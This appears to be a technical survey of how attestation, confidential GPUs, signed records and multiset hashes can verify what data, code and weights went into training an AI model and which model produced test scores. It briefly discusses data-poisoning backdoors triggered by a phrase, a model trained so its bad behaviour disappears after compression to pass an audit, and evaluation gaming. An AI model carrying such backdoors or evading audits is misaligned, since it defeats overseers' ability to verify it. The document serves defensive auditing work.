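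Each command to the GPU also takes longer, about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the step time rose from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it rose only from 2.50 to 2.59. They model the overhead as 12 microseconds per command, which predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds for the unbundled test, but they measured 3.7. The advice to bundle commands is sound, but the formula seems too simple.

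NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance with confidential computing enabled, and its tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. Schambach and colleagues found larger losses on a single H200, from 62.8 per cent with one request at a time to 35.0 per cent with 64. Older serving software probably explains much of the difference, since standard SGLang lost a similar share of its performance on the newer B200.

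Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up, so it should add little to a run of several days. An extra 8 to 17 hours is a real expense for the firm, but WarpGuard's recording of GPU control flow might add far more time.

### From one GPU to eight

Sources disagree about whether confidential computing works with more than one GPU. Ansari's April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, states that current implementations do not support multi-GPU workloads and therefore suit single-GPU checks better than frontier training. The claim comes from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, which added that NVIDIA had suggested support would arrive in the next generation.

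That generation, Blackwell, has arrived, and NVIDIA has added a multi-GPU mode for Hopper as well. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, part of its documentation for confidential containers, lists these combinations:

| GPU | One GPU | Several GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes | Not listed |

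Protected PCIe mode requires an NVIDIA system with eight Hopper GPUs. Blackwell adds NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs. Some of the confusion may come from the order in which the features appeared, since NVIDIA's release notes for an earlier Blackwell driver describe a mode with one GPU per CVM. Verda already rents out the multi-GPU version with B200 GPUs and AMD processors, and lists the Intel version as coming soon.

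Ansari's claim is therefore out of date. Eight B200s together have well over a terabyte of memory, which is enough to fine-tune many open-weight models. The firm in the example could do the whole job on one server and give the auditor reports that cover every GPU.

NVIDIA's container platform also requires all GPUs on the host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. A supported set-up therefore cannot mix confidential and ordinary GPUs on the same host, but the auditor should check the individual reports rather than assume the firm followed the documentation.

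### Racks and training clusters

NVIDIA's newer systems extend the protected area to a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that rack-scale confidential computing would come with the Rubin generation, due in the second half of the year. On its product page, NVIDIA now describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and says the rack is in full production.

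On 21 October, NVIDIA also extended support to previous-generation racks. The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026) lists the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin systems among the additions. It also reports that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max instances, which use the GB300 version of the rack.

The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model developer controls a dedicated server without a hypervisor. It protects the developer's model from the cloud provider, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, the tenant's host software and administrators must still be trusted. In the example, the tenant is the firm, so the auditor would need measured boot and a reviewed image for the entire host.

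Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a server because a missing or substituted part is easier to overlook. The CC Summit (2026) programme includes an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one trusted system. The verifier needs a list of the expected parts and a valid report from each, since 71 valid GPU reports from a 72-GPU rack leave one GPU unattested.

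Frontier training runs use many racks, and confidential computing is much less mature at that scale. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct access on the B200. The data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, passing through the encrypted bounce buffers at both ends.

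They didn't measure the effect on training, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Encrypted transfers between a CPU and a GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second. Large B200 servers commonly have a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, which can carry 50 gigabytes per second. The detour would therefore leave at most about a fifth of the network's speed for traffic between servers. This might not matter much for a job that exchanges little data between servers, but one that synchronises all its GPUs at every step could slow down severely.

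The TDISP standard should eventually remove the detour by letting a CVM admit a GPU or network card directly into its protected area. It needs support from the processor, the GPU and the network card, which the B200 system in the benchmark did not yet have. In its talk, NVIDIA also promised a multi-node solution for Vera Rubin. Until independent measurements of such systems appear, a firm can attest each server in a cluster separately and have the servers check one another before exchanging data, but it is not known how fast or reliable this would be with thousands of GPUs.

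Coverage also depends on who made the chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs, its own AI processors, do not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic trains and deploys models on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. If the firm had rented TPUs, the auditor could still get a signed record of the software on the host, but no equivalent evidence about the chips that did the training.

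## Linking training data, code and weights to attested machines

Attestation can show what software ran on a server, but the firm's provenance claim is about files. A program must also hash those files, link the inputs to the output and save the result for the auditor. Repeating the training would not establish whether the claim is true. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the same code and data can give different weights on each run, and that retraining a large model costs too much anyway.

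### What a signed record shows

Software suppliers already sign records of what they built and how. Four formats now cover models as well.

| Format | What the signer states | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | These files make up the model | How anybody trained it |
| SLSA | This process built the artefact | Whether the process ran as described |
| in-toto | This party carried out this step, in this order | Whether that party did what it signed for |
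| C2PA | These ingredients went into the model | Whether anybody used them |

OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, treats a model as a folder of files. The signer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way.

Such a signature is useful against impostors. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions security researchers who uploaded malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to the Hugging Face model hub to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it. A signature from Meta would identify the genuine models. But Maruseac also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If the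 company had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid.

C2PA began as a standard for tracing photographs and news footage. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that the record for a fine-tuned model list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, each with its hash. Such a record would cover almost exactly what the firm claims. But if the firm trained on dataset E and signed a record listing dataset D, the signature would still be valid, as it would in the other three formats. As with any list the firm signs itself, the auditor has to trust the firm to list the right dataset.

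Signed records can also mislead by leaving something out. Model Signing currently allows one claim per signature file, so a model with a long history needs dozens of files. Maruseac's group plans to combine these files in version 2. One proposal puts each signed claim on its own line, but Maruseac notes that someone could delete a line. If that line recorded a second round of fine-tuning, the remaining signatures would still be valid.

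C2PA has an optional field for attestation evidence from the machine that made the model, but producing useful evidence is harder than providing a field for it.

### AICert, step by step

AICert is the most direct attempt to do it with a TPM. Mithril Security, a French start-up, built it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. It fine-tunes a model on a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud and returns a proof file signed with the virtual TPM's attestation key. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's *AICert* (2023) repository describe the process:

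1. Somebody builds a fixed system image that contains the operating system, the AICert server and Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program. The build also produces a file of expected PCR values.
2. AICert starts a new virtual machine from this image, and measured boot fills the lower PCRs.
3. The server hashes its own certificate into PCR 15. The firm's client checks a quote before it sends anything, so it knows that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured system.
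4. The client sends a settings file that names exact versions of the base model and the dataset. The server downloads them and extends their hashes into PCR 14.
5. Axolotl trains the model in a container with no connection to the outside.
6. The server extends the hashes of the outputs, including the final weights, into PCR 8.
7. The server requests a quote over all these registers and returns it with the weights.

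| PCR | Contents | Where the expected value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Virtual firmware | The image's measurement file |
| 4 | Kernel and its initial files | The image's measurement file |
| 12 and 13 | Kernel command line and system extensions, which must be absent | Zeros |
| 15 | The server's certificate | The user checks it by hand |
| 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | The user checks it by hand |
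| 8 | Outputs | The user checks it by hand |

(Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says at one point that inputs and outputs go into "the last two PCRs", but its own detailed description gives 14 and 8.)

Only a restart clears PCRs 8, 14 and 15, so the firm can't erase an unwanted hash while the machine is running. The cloud provider could, because it runs the virtual TPM, and Mithril Security acknowledges that AICert requires trust in the provider.

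The server program connects the inputs to the outputs by hashing the inputs, training on them and hashing the outputs. The quote alone does not show this connection, because PCR 14 and PCR 8 are separate registers and the TPM does not record what happened between the two sets of hashes. If one machine ran two jobs without restarting, both registers would hold the hashes of both jobs, and nothing in them would show which dataset produced which weights. AICert avoids this by creating a new machine for every job.

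### What AICert leaves exposed

The example in the repository identifies the base model and dataset by SHA-1 hashes. This is a poor choice when the firm prepares its own dataset, because the firm could in principle make two versions with the same hash, show the auditor a harmless one, and train on the other. Using SHA-256 would prevent this with almost no overhead.

AICert's default machine uses an NVIDIA A100, which predates GPUs with a confidential mode, so the proof file has no signed evidence from the GPU. Aguirre and Millet named Azure's confidential GPUs as their next step. The proof file does include the amount of computation, but this figure comes from the training program itself, so an auditor can rely on it only as far as they rely on that program.

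The project also overstates what AICert can prove. AICert does not audit training data, so somebody has to inspect the data separately. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says this, but earlier on the same page it lists, among AICert's uses, proving that a model "was not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). Aguirre and Millet likewise write that a verifier can confirm the absence of backdoors, but concede later in the article that the project does not detect poisoned models or datasets.

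AICert looks dormant. When a public index of software projects last checked the repository, in May 2025, the most recent push was from 25 June 2024, and the repository still carried a warning against production use. Millet's *AICert v1.0* calls it a proof of concept for fine-tuning. It is still a good worked example because it shows how little is needed once a measured image controls the whole job, but the firm should not base an audit on it today.

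### Atlas and linked records

AICert covers one training job, but most models go through several steps, often at different companies. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, presents a system that records each step and links the records together.

An *attestation client* runs next to the training software. It hashes every file that enters or leaves a step and collects details such as the settings and the state of the machine. The step runs in a CVM, and the client signs its record with a key generated there. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. If R1 is the record for cleaning the data, the training record is roughly

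R2 = Sign(H(dataset), H(base model), H(code), H(final weights), H(R1))

Linked records are an improvement on a file of independent signatures. An auditor can start from the final weights and follow R2 back to R1 and so on to the raw data. If the firm later replaced R1 with a more flattering version, its hash would no longer match the one in R2. If the firm deleted R1, R2 would still contain the missing record's hash.

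The client sends the records to a *transparency log*, which accepts new entries but can't alter old ones without detection. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, much as dm-verity does with disk blocks. Anybody who holds the root hash can check whether a record is in the log, using about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. If the auditor and the firm's customers consult the same log, the firm can't show them different histories.

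The verifier first checks the signatures and compares each file with its reference value. It then uses the CVM's evidence to check that the step ran as expected, and finally follows the links as far back as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One used a BERT model, a fairly small language model for analysing text. The other used BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and ran on ordinary Intel processors. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in every test, mostly from generating the records. Caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary and are given as upper limits without the underlying times, so they show little more than that the approach is workable.

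An auditor using Atlas must trust the log's operator to hold accurate reference values, so someone must already have decided which dataset hash is correct. The log can reveal undeclared inputs, as the paper argues, but only if they pass through the client. A training script could fetch a second dataset by another route without it appearing in the record, unless the measured system blocks that route. Atlas also leaves the GPU outside its protected area.

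### Laminator: measuring inside an enclave

Atlas records that files passed through a pipeline. Laminator, from researchers at Aalto University and the University of Waterloo, attests how the files are related, for example that a model was produced by training on a particular dataset with particular settings. It runs an ordinary PyTorch program inside an *enclave*, a region of memory that Intel SGX protects from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. A component called the measurer hashes the inputs and outputs, and the processor signs those hashes together with the hash of the enclave's code.

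*Laminator* (2024) calls the resulting collection of attestations and certificates an *assertion bundle*. A verifier checks the bundle and turns it into a verifiable model card, a version of the short document in which developers describe a model. The certificates supply information that computation cannot, such as a trusted organisation's statement about where a dataset came from.

Attestation adds very little time. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures. Starting the enclave took 36.5 seconds, preparing the data 4.4 seconds, training 514 seconds and producing the proof 5.4 milliseconds. In later tests, summarised in Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, proof of training added at most 0.32 per cent overhead.

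But these were small classifiers running on a CPU. SGX cannot include a GPU in the enclave, and Laminator requires the whole dataset to fit in protected memory. Neither restriction is acceptable for a large language model.

### Why one hash fails for a large dataset

The same research group, which also built the EVOLVE monitor, later addressed both problems in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). *PAL\*M* uses a CVM with a confidential GPU, and a different kind of hash for the data.

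Large training sets stay on disk, and the training program reads records as it needs them, usually in random order. Because the host controls the disk, it can swap records after the program hashes the whole file but before it reads them for training. The program can instead hash each record as it arrives and extend a running value, as a PCR does, but the result then depends on the order of the records. A random order gives a different value on every run, so the auditor has no expected value to compare it with.

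A *multiset hash* gives the same result in any order. PAL\*M turns each record d, joined to its position i in the dataset, into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH(D) = h(d1 || 1) × h(d2 || 2) × … × h(dn || n) mod q

where h is a hash function and q is a large prime, 2,048 bits long in the prototype. A toy version with q = 101 shows how it works. Let three records have the hashes 5, 20 and 30. Their product is 3,000, which leaves 71 when divided by 101, and multiplication gives 71 whichever record comes first. If the disk supplies a poisoned record with hash 21 in place of the 20, the result is 19. If the program reads record 1 twice and never reads record 3, the result is 96.

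The program joins each record to the position it requested before hashing, so swapped records get different hashes. Without the positions, the disk could return record 3 when the program asked for record 2, and vice versa, without changing the product.

As with the toy PCR, small numbers make forgery easy. Two false records that both have the hash 10 could replace the 5 and the 20, since 10 × 10 = 5 × 20. With a 2,048-bit prime, the difficulty of finding such a combination depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known efficient solution on an ordinary computer. The proof assumes that h spreads its values over the whole range up to q. The prototype builds h from SHA-256, which produces only 256 bits, so an auditor should check that the code expands this output to cover the range.

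Checking each disk block against a root hash, as dm-verity does, would also stop the swap, but it would show only that every record the program read came from D, not that the program read all of D. The multiset hash shows that the program read every record exactly once. This suits a claim such as "we trained on the full safety dataset", but the method is awkward for a run that stops partway through. Two complete passes are manageable because the verifier can square the expected value (71 becomes 92 in the toy version). For partial reading, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a hash tree like dm-verity's.

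The multiset hash does not record the order of the training data, which can affect the finished model. The auditor therefore needs the attested settings to include the random seed that determines that order.

### From a multiset hash to a fine-tuning record

For fine-tuning, the statement PAL\*M attests is

M_final = Opt(M_base, tokenizer, settings, dataset)

where Opt is a named fine-tuning method. The measured software hashes every item in this equation, adds the GPU's attestation and puts the result into the requester's field of the processor's report. An auditor can then combine records. A proof of fine-tuning might name dataset P, and a *proof of preprocessing* might show that P is the tokenized version of D.

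A dataset's publisher normally lists a SHA-256 hash, which nobody can convert into a multiset hash without the data. PAL\*M therefore offers a *proof of binding*, in which the measured software reads the dataset once, computes both hashes and attests that both come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from books. At that rate, the whole collection would take a little over nine hours, but the proof only has to be generated once.

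The auditor need not be online during the run, because whoever starts the job supplies the challenge. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving it from a timestamp. If the person starting the job works for the firm, they could easily invent a timestamp, so an unpredictable public number would be safer.

### What PAL\*M costs

The prototype ran on an Intel server with TDX and one H100 GPU. The table gives times with and without PAL\*M. Both sets of runs took place inside a CVM, with any dataset left on disk.

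| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to lower precision | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
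| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| A chat session with 50 questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead of common operations below 11 per cent, though by their own method the Llama exam and chat session come to 11.2 and 11.4 per cent. They divide the extra time by the total time, which includes the extra time, so their percentages are smaller than those in the table. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter for training, but it is large for the single answer, which took three times as long and which they report as 66 per cent overhead.

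Hashing one record into the product takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the program does with the record. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but matters much more for preprocessing, which takes only 4. In one test, a version based on elliptic curves nearly halved the hashing time. Its timing depends on the data, however, so the paper recommends it only for public datasets.

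For the firm's 72-hour run, an increase of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent means an extra 60 to 90 minutes, on top of the CVM's own overhead. The firm may be able to avoid most of this extra time by loading its dataset into protected memory and hashing it once with SHA-256. In these tests, that reduced the overhead to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent for a fine-tuning dataset of about 52,000 examples, which fitted easily in protected memory because it took up less than 90 megabytes. Multiset hashing is mainly for the very large datasets used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

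Pretraining also needs many servers. In principle, multiset hashes allow each server to hash its own share of the data and the verifier to multiply the results. In the toy version, a server that reads the first two records reports 100, another reports 30, and together they give 71. But PAL\*M has run only on one server with one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to later work.

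### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The modelled attacker controls the network, disk and host but can't break the cryptography. They modelled four cases, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private. Tamarin proved the lemmas for each case in under 90 seconds. It proved, for example, that whenever the verifier accepts a report, the processor's quoting enclave signed it and the system image it names had already been installed.

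This rules out mistakes in message design, which are easy to overlook. It does not verify the Python code that does the hashing. The model represents training as an abstract function whose output is correct by definition, so it does not cover bugs in the real training program. It also treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit.

For datasets on disk, the Tamarin proof assumes that two runs with equal multiset hashes read the same sequence of records, and its model reads them in ascending order. When real runs read records in random order, their hashes can match even if their sequences differ. A separate proof on paper therefore covers the property the auditor needs. It shows that anyone who could insert a wrong record undetected, in any order, could also find two different collections with the same multiset hash.

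### Proofs that do not rely on trusted hardware

All four systems require the auditor to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider. A *zero-knowledge proof* of training would remove that requirement. The firm would publish hashes of its data and weights, along with a mathematical proof that running the stated algorithm on that data gives those weights. Anybody could check the proof without seeing the data, and a dishonest provider could not help the firm forge it.

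The obstacle is the computation that proofs of training require. Asokan cites work from 2024 in which a proof took about 15 minutes for each training step. Chantasantitam and colleagues identify the model as VGG11, an image classifier much smaller than a modern language model. At that rate, a short run of 1,000 steps would take 250 hours to prove. Researchers have since published zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning language models, but Chantasantitam and colleagues still consider the approach too computationally demanding for practical use.

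*Proof-of-learning* reduces the computation needed for verification by repeating only part of the training. The trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records which data came between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training for those and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints. The verifier can't require an exact match because small differences in GPU arithmetic add up. The checkpoints also need considerable storage, with 100 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights taking up 1.4 terabytes.

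Attackers also exploit this tolerance. A forger can invent a series of checkpoints and data that passes the comparison without reproducing the training. Asokan points to two papers that found such weaknesses, one by Zhang and colleagues in 2022 and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* by Fang and colleagues in 2023. Checking more intervals helps against a careless forger but brings the computation required closer to that of retraining.

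| Method | What the auditor relies on | Reported cost of proving training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | The cloud provider | None, according to Mithril Security | No GPU evidence, apparently dormant |
| Atlas | Processor maker and log operator | Under 8% | GPU outside the protected area |
| Laminator | Intel | Up to 0.32%, small classifiers | CPU only |
| PAL\*M | Intel and NVIDIA | 1.4–5.9%, beyond the cost of the CVM | One server so far |
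| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography | About 15 minutes per step for VGG11 | Far too slow for large models |
| Proof-of-learning | The closeness of repeated steps | Stored checkpoints and partial retraining | Published forgeries |

For a language model in 2026, PAL\*M's approach is the most convincing of the six because it is the only one that includes the GPU with overhead the firm would hardly notice. None of the six checks what the data contains, only its hash, and even a perfect zero-knowledge proof has this limit.

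### Correct hashes and false claims

The auditor's fifth premise is that the measured items are the ones the provenance claim refers to. This is easy to check if the claim lists every file's hash. But people usually describe the training data as "clean", "public" or "properly licensed" instead, and any of those descriptions can be false even if every hash is correct.

Suppose somebody has planted documents in the firm's dataset that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The dataset's hash would still match the one in the claim, because the measured software hashes the poisoned documents along with the rest. An internet draft by Sharif cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a language model of any size. In a dataset of a million documents, that is one in 4,000. An auditor would have to recognise a poisoned document when reading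 it, and reading 1,000 documents at random would give only a 22 per cent chance of encountering one. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 12,000.

The attested hash becomes more useful after someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned. Maruseac describes feeding signed provenance records into GUAC, a tool that maps software dependencies. An operator could mark the dataset as bad and get a list of every model trained on it. With attested records, a firm could not keep its model off that list by naming a different dataset.

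An auditor may also have a genuine hash of the training data but no known dataset that matches it. For example, the firm may say it used a well-known public dataset, but the hash in the record differs from the published one. The mismatch may be innocent, since removing duplicates, tokenizing the text or downloading a later version would change the hash completely. Proofs of preprocessing and binding can connect the recorded hash to the public dataset if the firm made them at the time, or still has the data and makes them now. Otherwise, the hash commits the firm to one particular dataset without showing which one.

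An auditor may be able to query private data without seeing it. For example, a publisher who suspects that the firm trained on its books could supply a list of passages. A measured program would then search the dataset for them and attest both the number of matches and the dataset's hash. If the same hash appears in the training record, the count applies to the data the firm trained on. A search for exact passages would miss paraphrases and translations, so a result of zero is weaker evidence than a positive number.

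Licences are even harder to verify. Spoczynski and colleagues count a licence as part of a model's metadata, and they list false declarations by the producer among the threats. Software can hash a "free for commercial use" label, which stops the firm from altering it afterwards, but it can't determine whether the person who attached the label owned the work. If somebody copied a newspaper's archive and uploaded it under a free licence, the licence would be invalid even though every hash from upload to final weights was accurate.

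A signature from the copyright holder would be better evidence than a label from the uploader. C2PA records can include a statement on whether others may use a work to train AI, and a measured program could refuse any item whose owner forbids this. But an uploader can remove the record, so the program would also have to refuse items without one, which would exclude most text on the internet. The auditor will mostly have to rely on contracts and the reputation of whoever assembled the dataset to check licences.

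The firm's record begins with the hash of an open-weight model, which the auditor can compare with the hash on the developer's website. If the developer published no attested record of its own, the auditor can conclude that the firm's fine-tuning used only dataset D, but not that the final model never learned from a certain book, because the book may have been in the developer's data. Nobody can create the missing record later for an existing model, since retraining would produce different weights. C2PA recommends that developers record each checkpoint during training, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as its ingredients.

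A dishonest firm could exploit that gap by training the published model on forbidden data on an unattested machine, calling the result its "base model", and then fine-tuning it briefly on clean data with full attestation. The record would correctly show a base model, a clean dataset and the final weights. To prevent this, the auditor should accept a base model only if its hash matches a release that an independent developer published before the firm's project began, or if it comes with an attested record that traces it back to such a release.

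## Linking test results and outputs to a particular model

The training record ends with the hash of the final weights. When the firm starts selling access to the model, customers will want to know how it did in safety tests and whether it is the model answering them. Those questions involve three separate claims:

- **Score.** The model with hash h obtained result R on test T.
- **Loading.** This server has loaded the weights with hash h.
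- **Output.** The model with hash h produced answer x to prompt p.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The firm could test one model and deploy another, or load the tested model and still send some requests to a cheaper one.

### Attestable Audits

A model's owner rarely wants to hand over the weights, and an auditor rarely wants to hand over the test questions, because the owner could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides send their material to an enclave instead:

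1. The enclave starts from a public system image, generates a key pair and publishes a signed report with the image's measurements and the public key.
2. The owner checks the report and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model's code and the test code from interfering with the measurements.
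4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, signs a statement linking them to the result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. To serve customers, a second enclave includes the log entries in its own signed report and loads the model. If the hash of the weights is wrong, it shuts down.
6. A customer checks that report and encrypts a prompt to the second enclave, which returns the answer with a signed statement of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

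The fourth step of the paper's pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the result separately, so anyone who controls the connection could substitute a better score without invalidating the signature. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the result as part of the statement. An implementation should sign both hashes and the result together.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

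| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no enclave | L40S GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of the cost comes from running a language model on a CPU. The enclave reduced speed by only 10 per cent, but it required a server that cost twice as much.

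Confidential GPUs should remove most of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid have run confidential workloads on eight GPUs, although Schnabl and colleagues had expected confidential GPUs to be limited to models that fit on one.

### A pilot with a commercial model

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, decrypted and judged the answers, so the attested environment produced the answers but not the score. The paper puts the computing overhead below 5 per cent, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and gives no measurement of its own.

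Google supplied the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system image exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. The pilot therefore protects well against test prompts leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a model owner determined to cheat. The procedure also doesn't compare the weights in the enclave with those used to serve Gemini's customers, so it supports only the claim about the score.

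An attested score can also be accurate but unrepresentative. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. Suppose 27 variants each have a 50 per cent chance of answering any of 500 questions correctly. Their scores will have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best score will be about 54.5 per cent on average, and attestation would confirm it. Because the auditor has to supply the test for every run, the auditor should publish the number of runs along with the result.

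### When the tested model is a compressed version

Schnabl and colleagues also describe a preparation step for models too large for the test enclave. An enclave compresses the full model M into a smaller model M_q by storing each weight in fewer bits, then signs the hashes of both. They argue that the owner can then deploy M and convince others that the audit of M_q is a valid approximation.

The signed statement shows that M_q came from M, but not that the two behave alike. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit weight has 16, so on average 4,096 original values map to each compressed one, although practical methods also store scaling factors that preserve some of the lost detail. Many different full models therefore compress to the same M_q and get the same score, even if they behave very differently at full precision. An owner who knows the compression method in advance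 could try to train a model whose bad behaviour disappears after compression.

The benchmark results offer limited reassurance, partly because nobody had tampered with the model tested. The compressed model in the enclave gave 12 toxic responses out of 500 and the 16-bit model gave 13, but the totals don't show whether the two failed on the same prompts. MMLU accuracy differed by 7.5 points, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could read.

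If the firm deploys M_q, the score applies directly. If it deploys M, it can accurately say only that a compressed version of the deployed model obtained the score. Customers need to check which model is deployed, because the serving enclave can attach M_q's score to answers from M. A full model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on one confidential H100, so testing it would be simpler than testing a compressed version.

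The auditor's fifth premise, that the measured items are the ones the claim names, can also fail in other ways. Customers use a product that includes a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), sampling settings and perhaps a filter on the answers. A fine-tuned model may also consist of the original weights plus an *adapter*, a small separate file of additional weights. If the hash leaves out the adapter, the firm can change the model's behaviour without changing the hash. A useful score statement should identify all these parts.

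### Records of what an AI agent did

The operator of an AI agent may keep a signed record of each action the agent takes, such as sending an email or editing a file, but the software that takes the action also writes the record. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes linking each record to a TPM quote within the IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334. The agent's software hashes the action's outcome together with a nonce and submits the hash as the quote's requester data. A PCR holds the model's digest.

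Sokolov tried this on a workstation with swtpm, a software TPM, using a simulated start-up and an invented action record.

| Test case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected PCR values and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different "model" digest in PCR 3 | Contested |
| An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

Sokolov presents the experiment as a feasibility test and makes no claim to hardware security. The digest in PCR 3 was a stand-in value because no model file was involved. The second case therefore shows only that a different measurement changes the register, as it does in any TPM. The experiment leaves out the most important case. If the operator ran a different model but extended PCR 3 with the approved model's digest, the verdict would still be "attested".

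PCR 3 is also a poor choice because the firmware profile reserves it for the settings of third-party code, so on a real server the firmware would already have extended it. In the toy register used earlier, x' = (7x + 3d + 1) mod 101, suppose the digests are 4 for a disk controller's settings, 1 for the separator and 10 for the model. The register's value becomes 13, then 95, then 90. If an administrator changes the settings so that their digest is 5, the same model produces a final value of 35. A verifier that compares only final values, as Sokolov's does, would wrongly report a different model. Using an unused register from PCRs 8 to 15 would avoid this, provided that a measured launcher hashes the model file.

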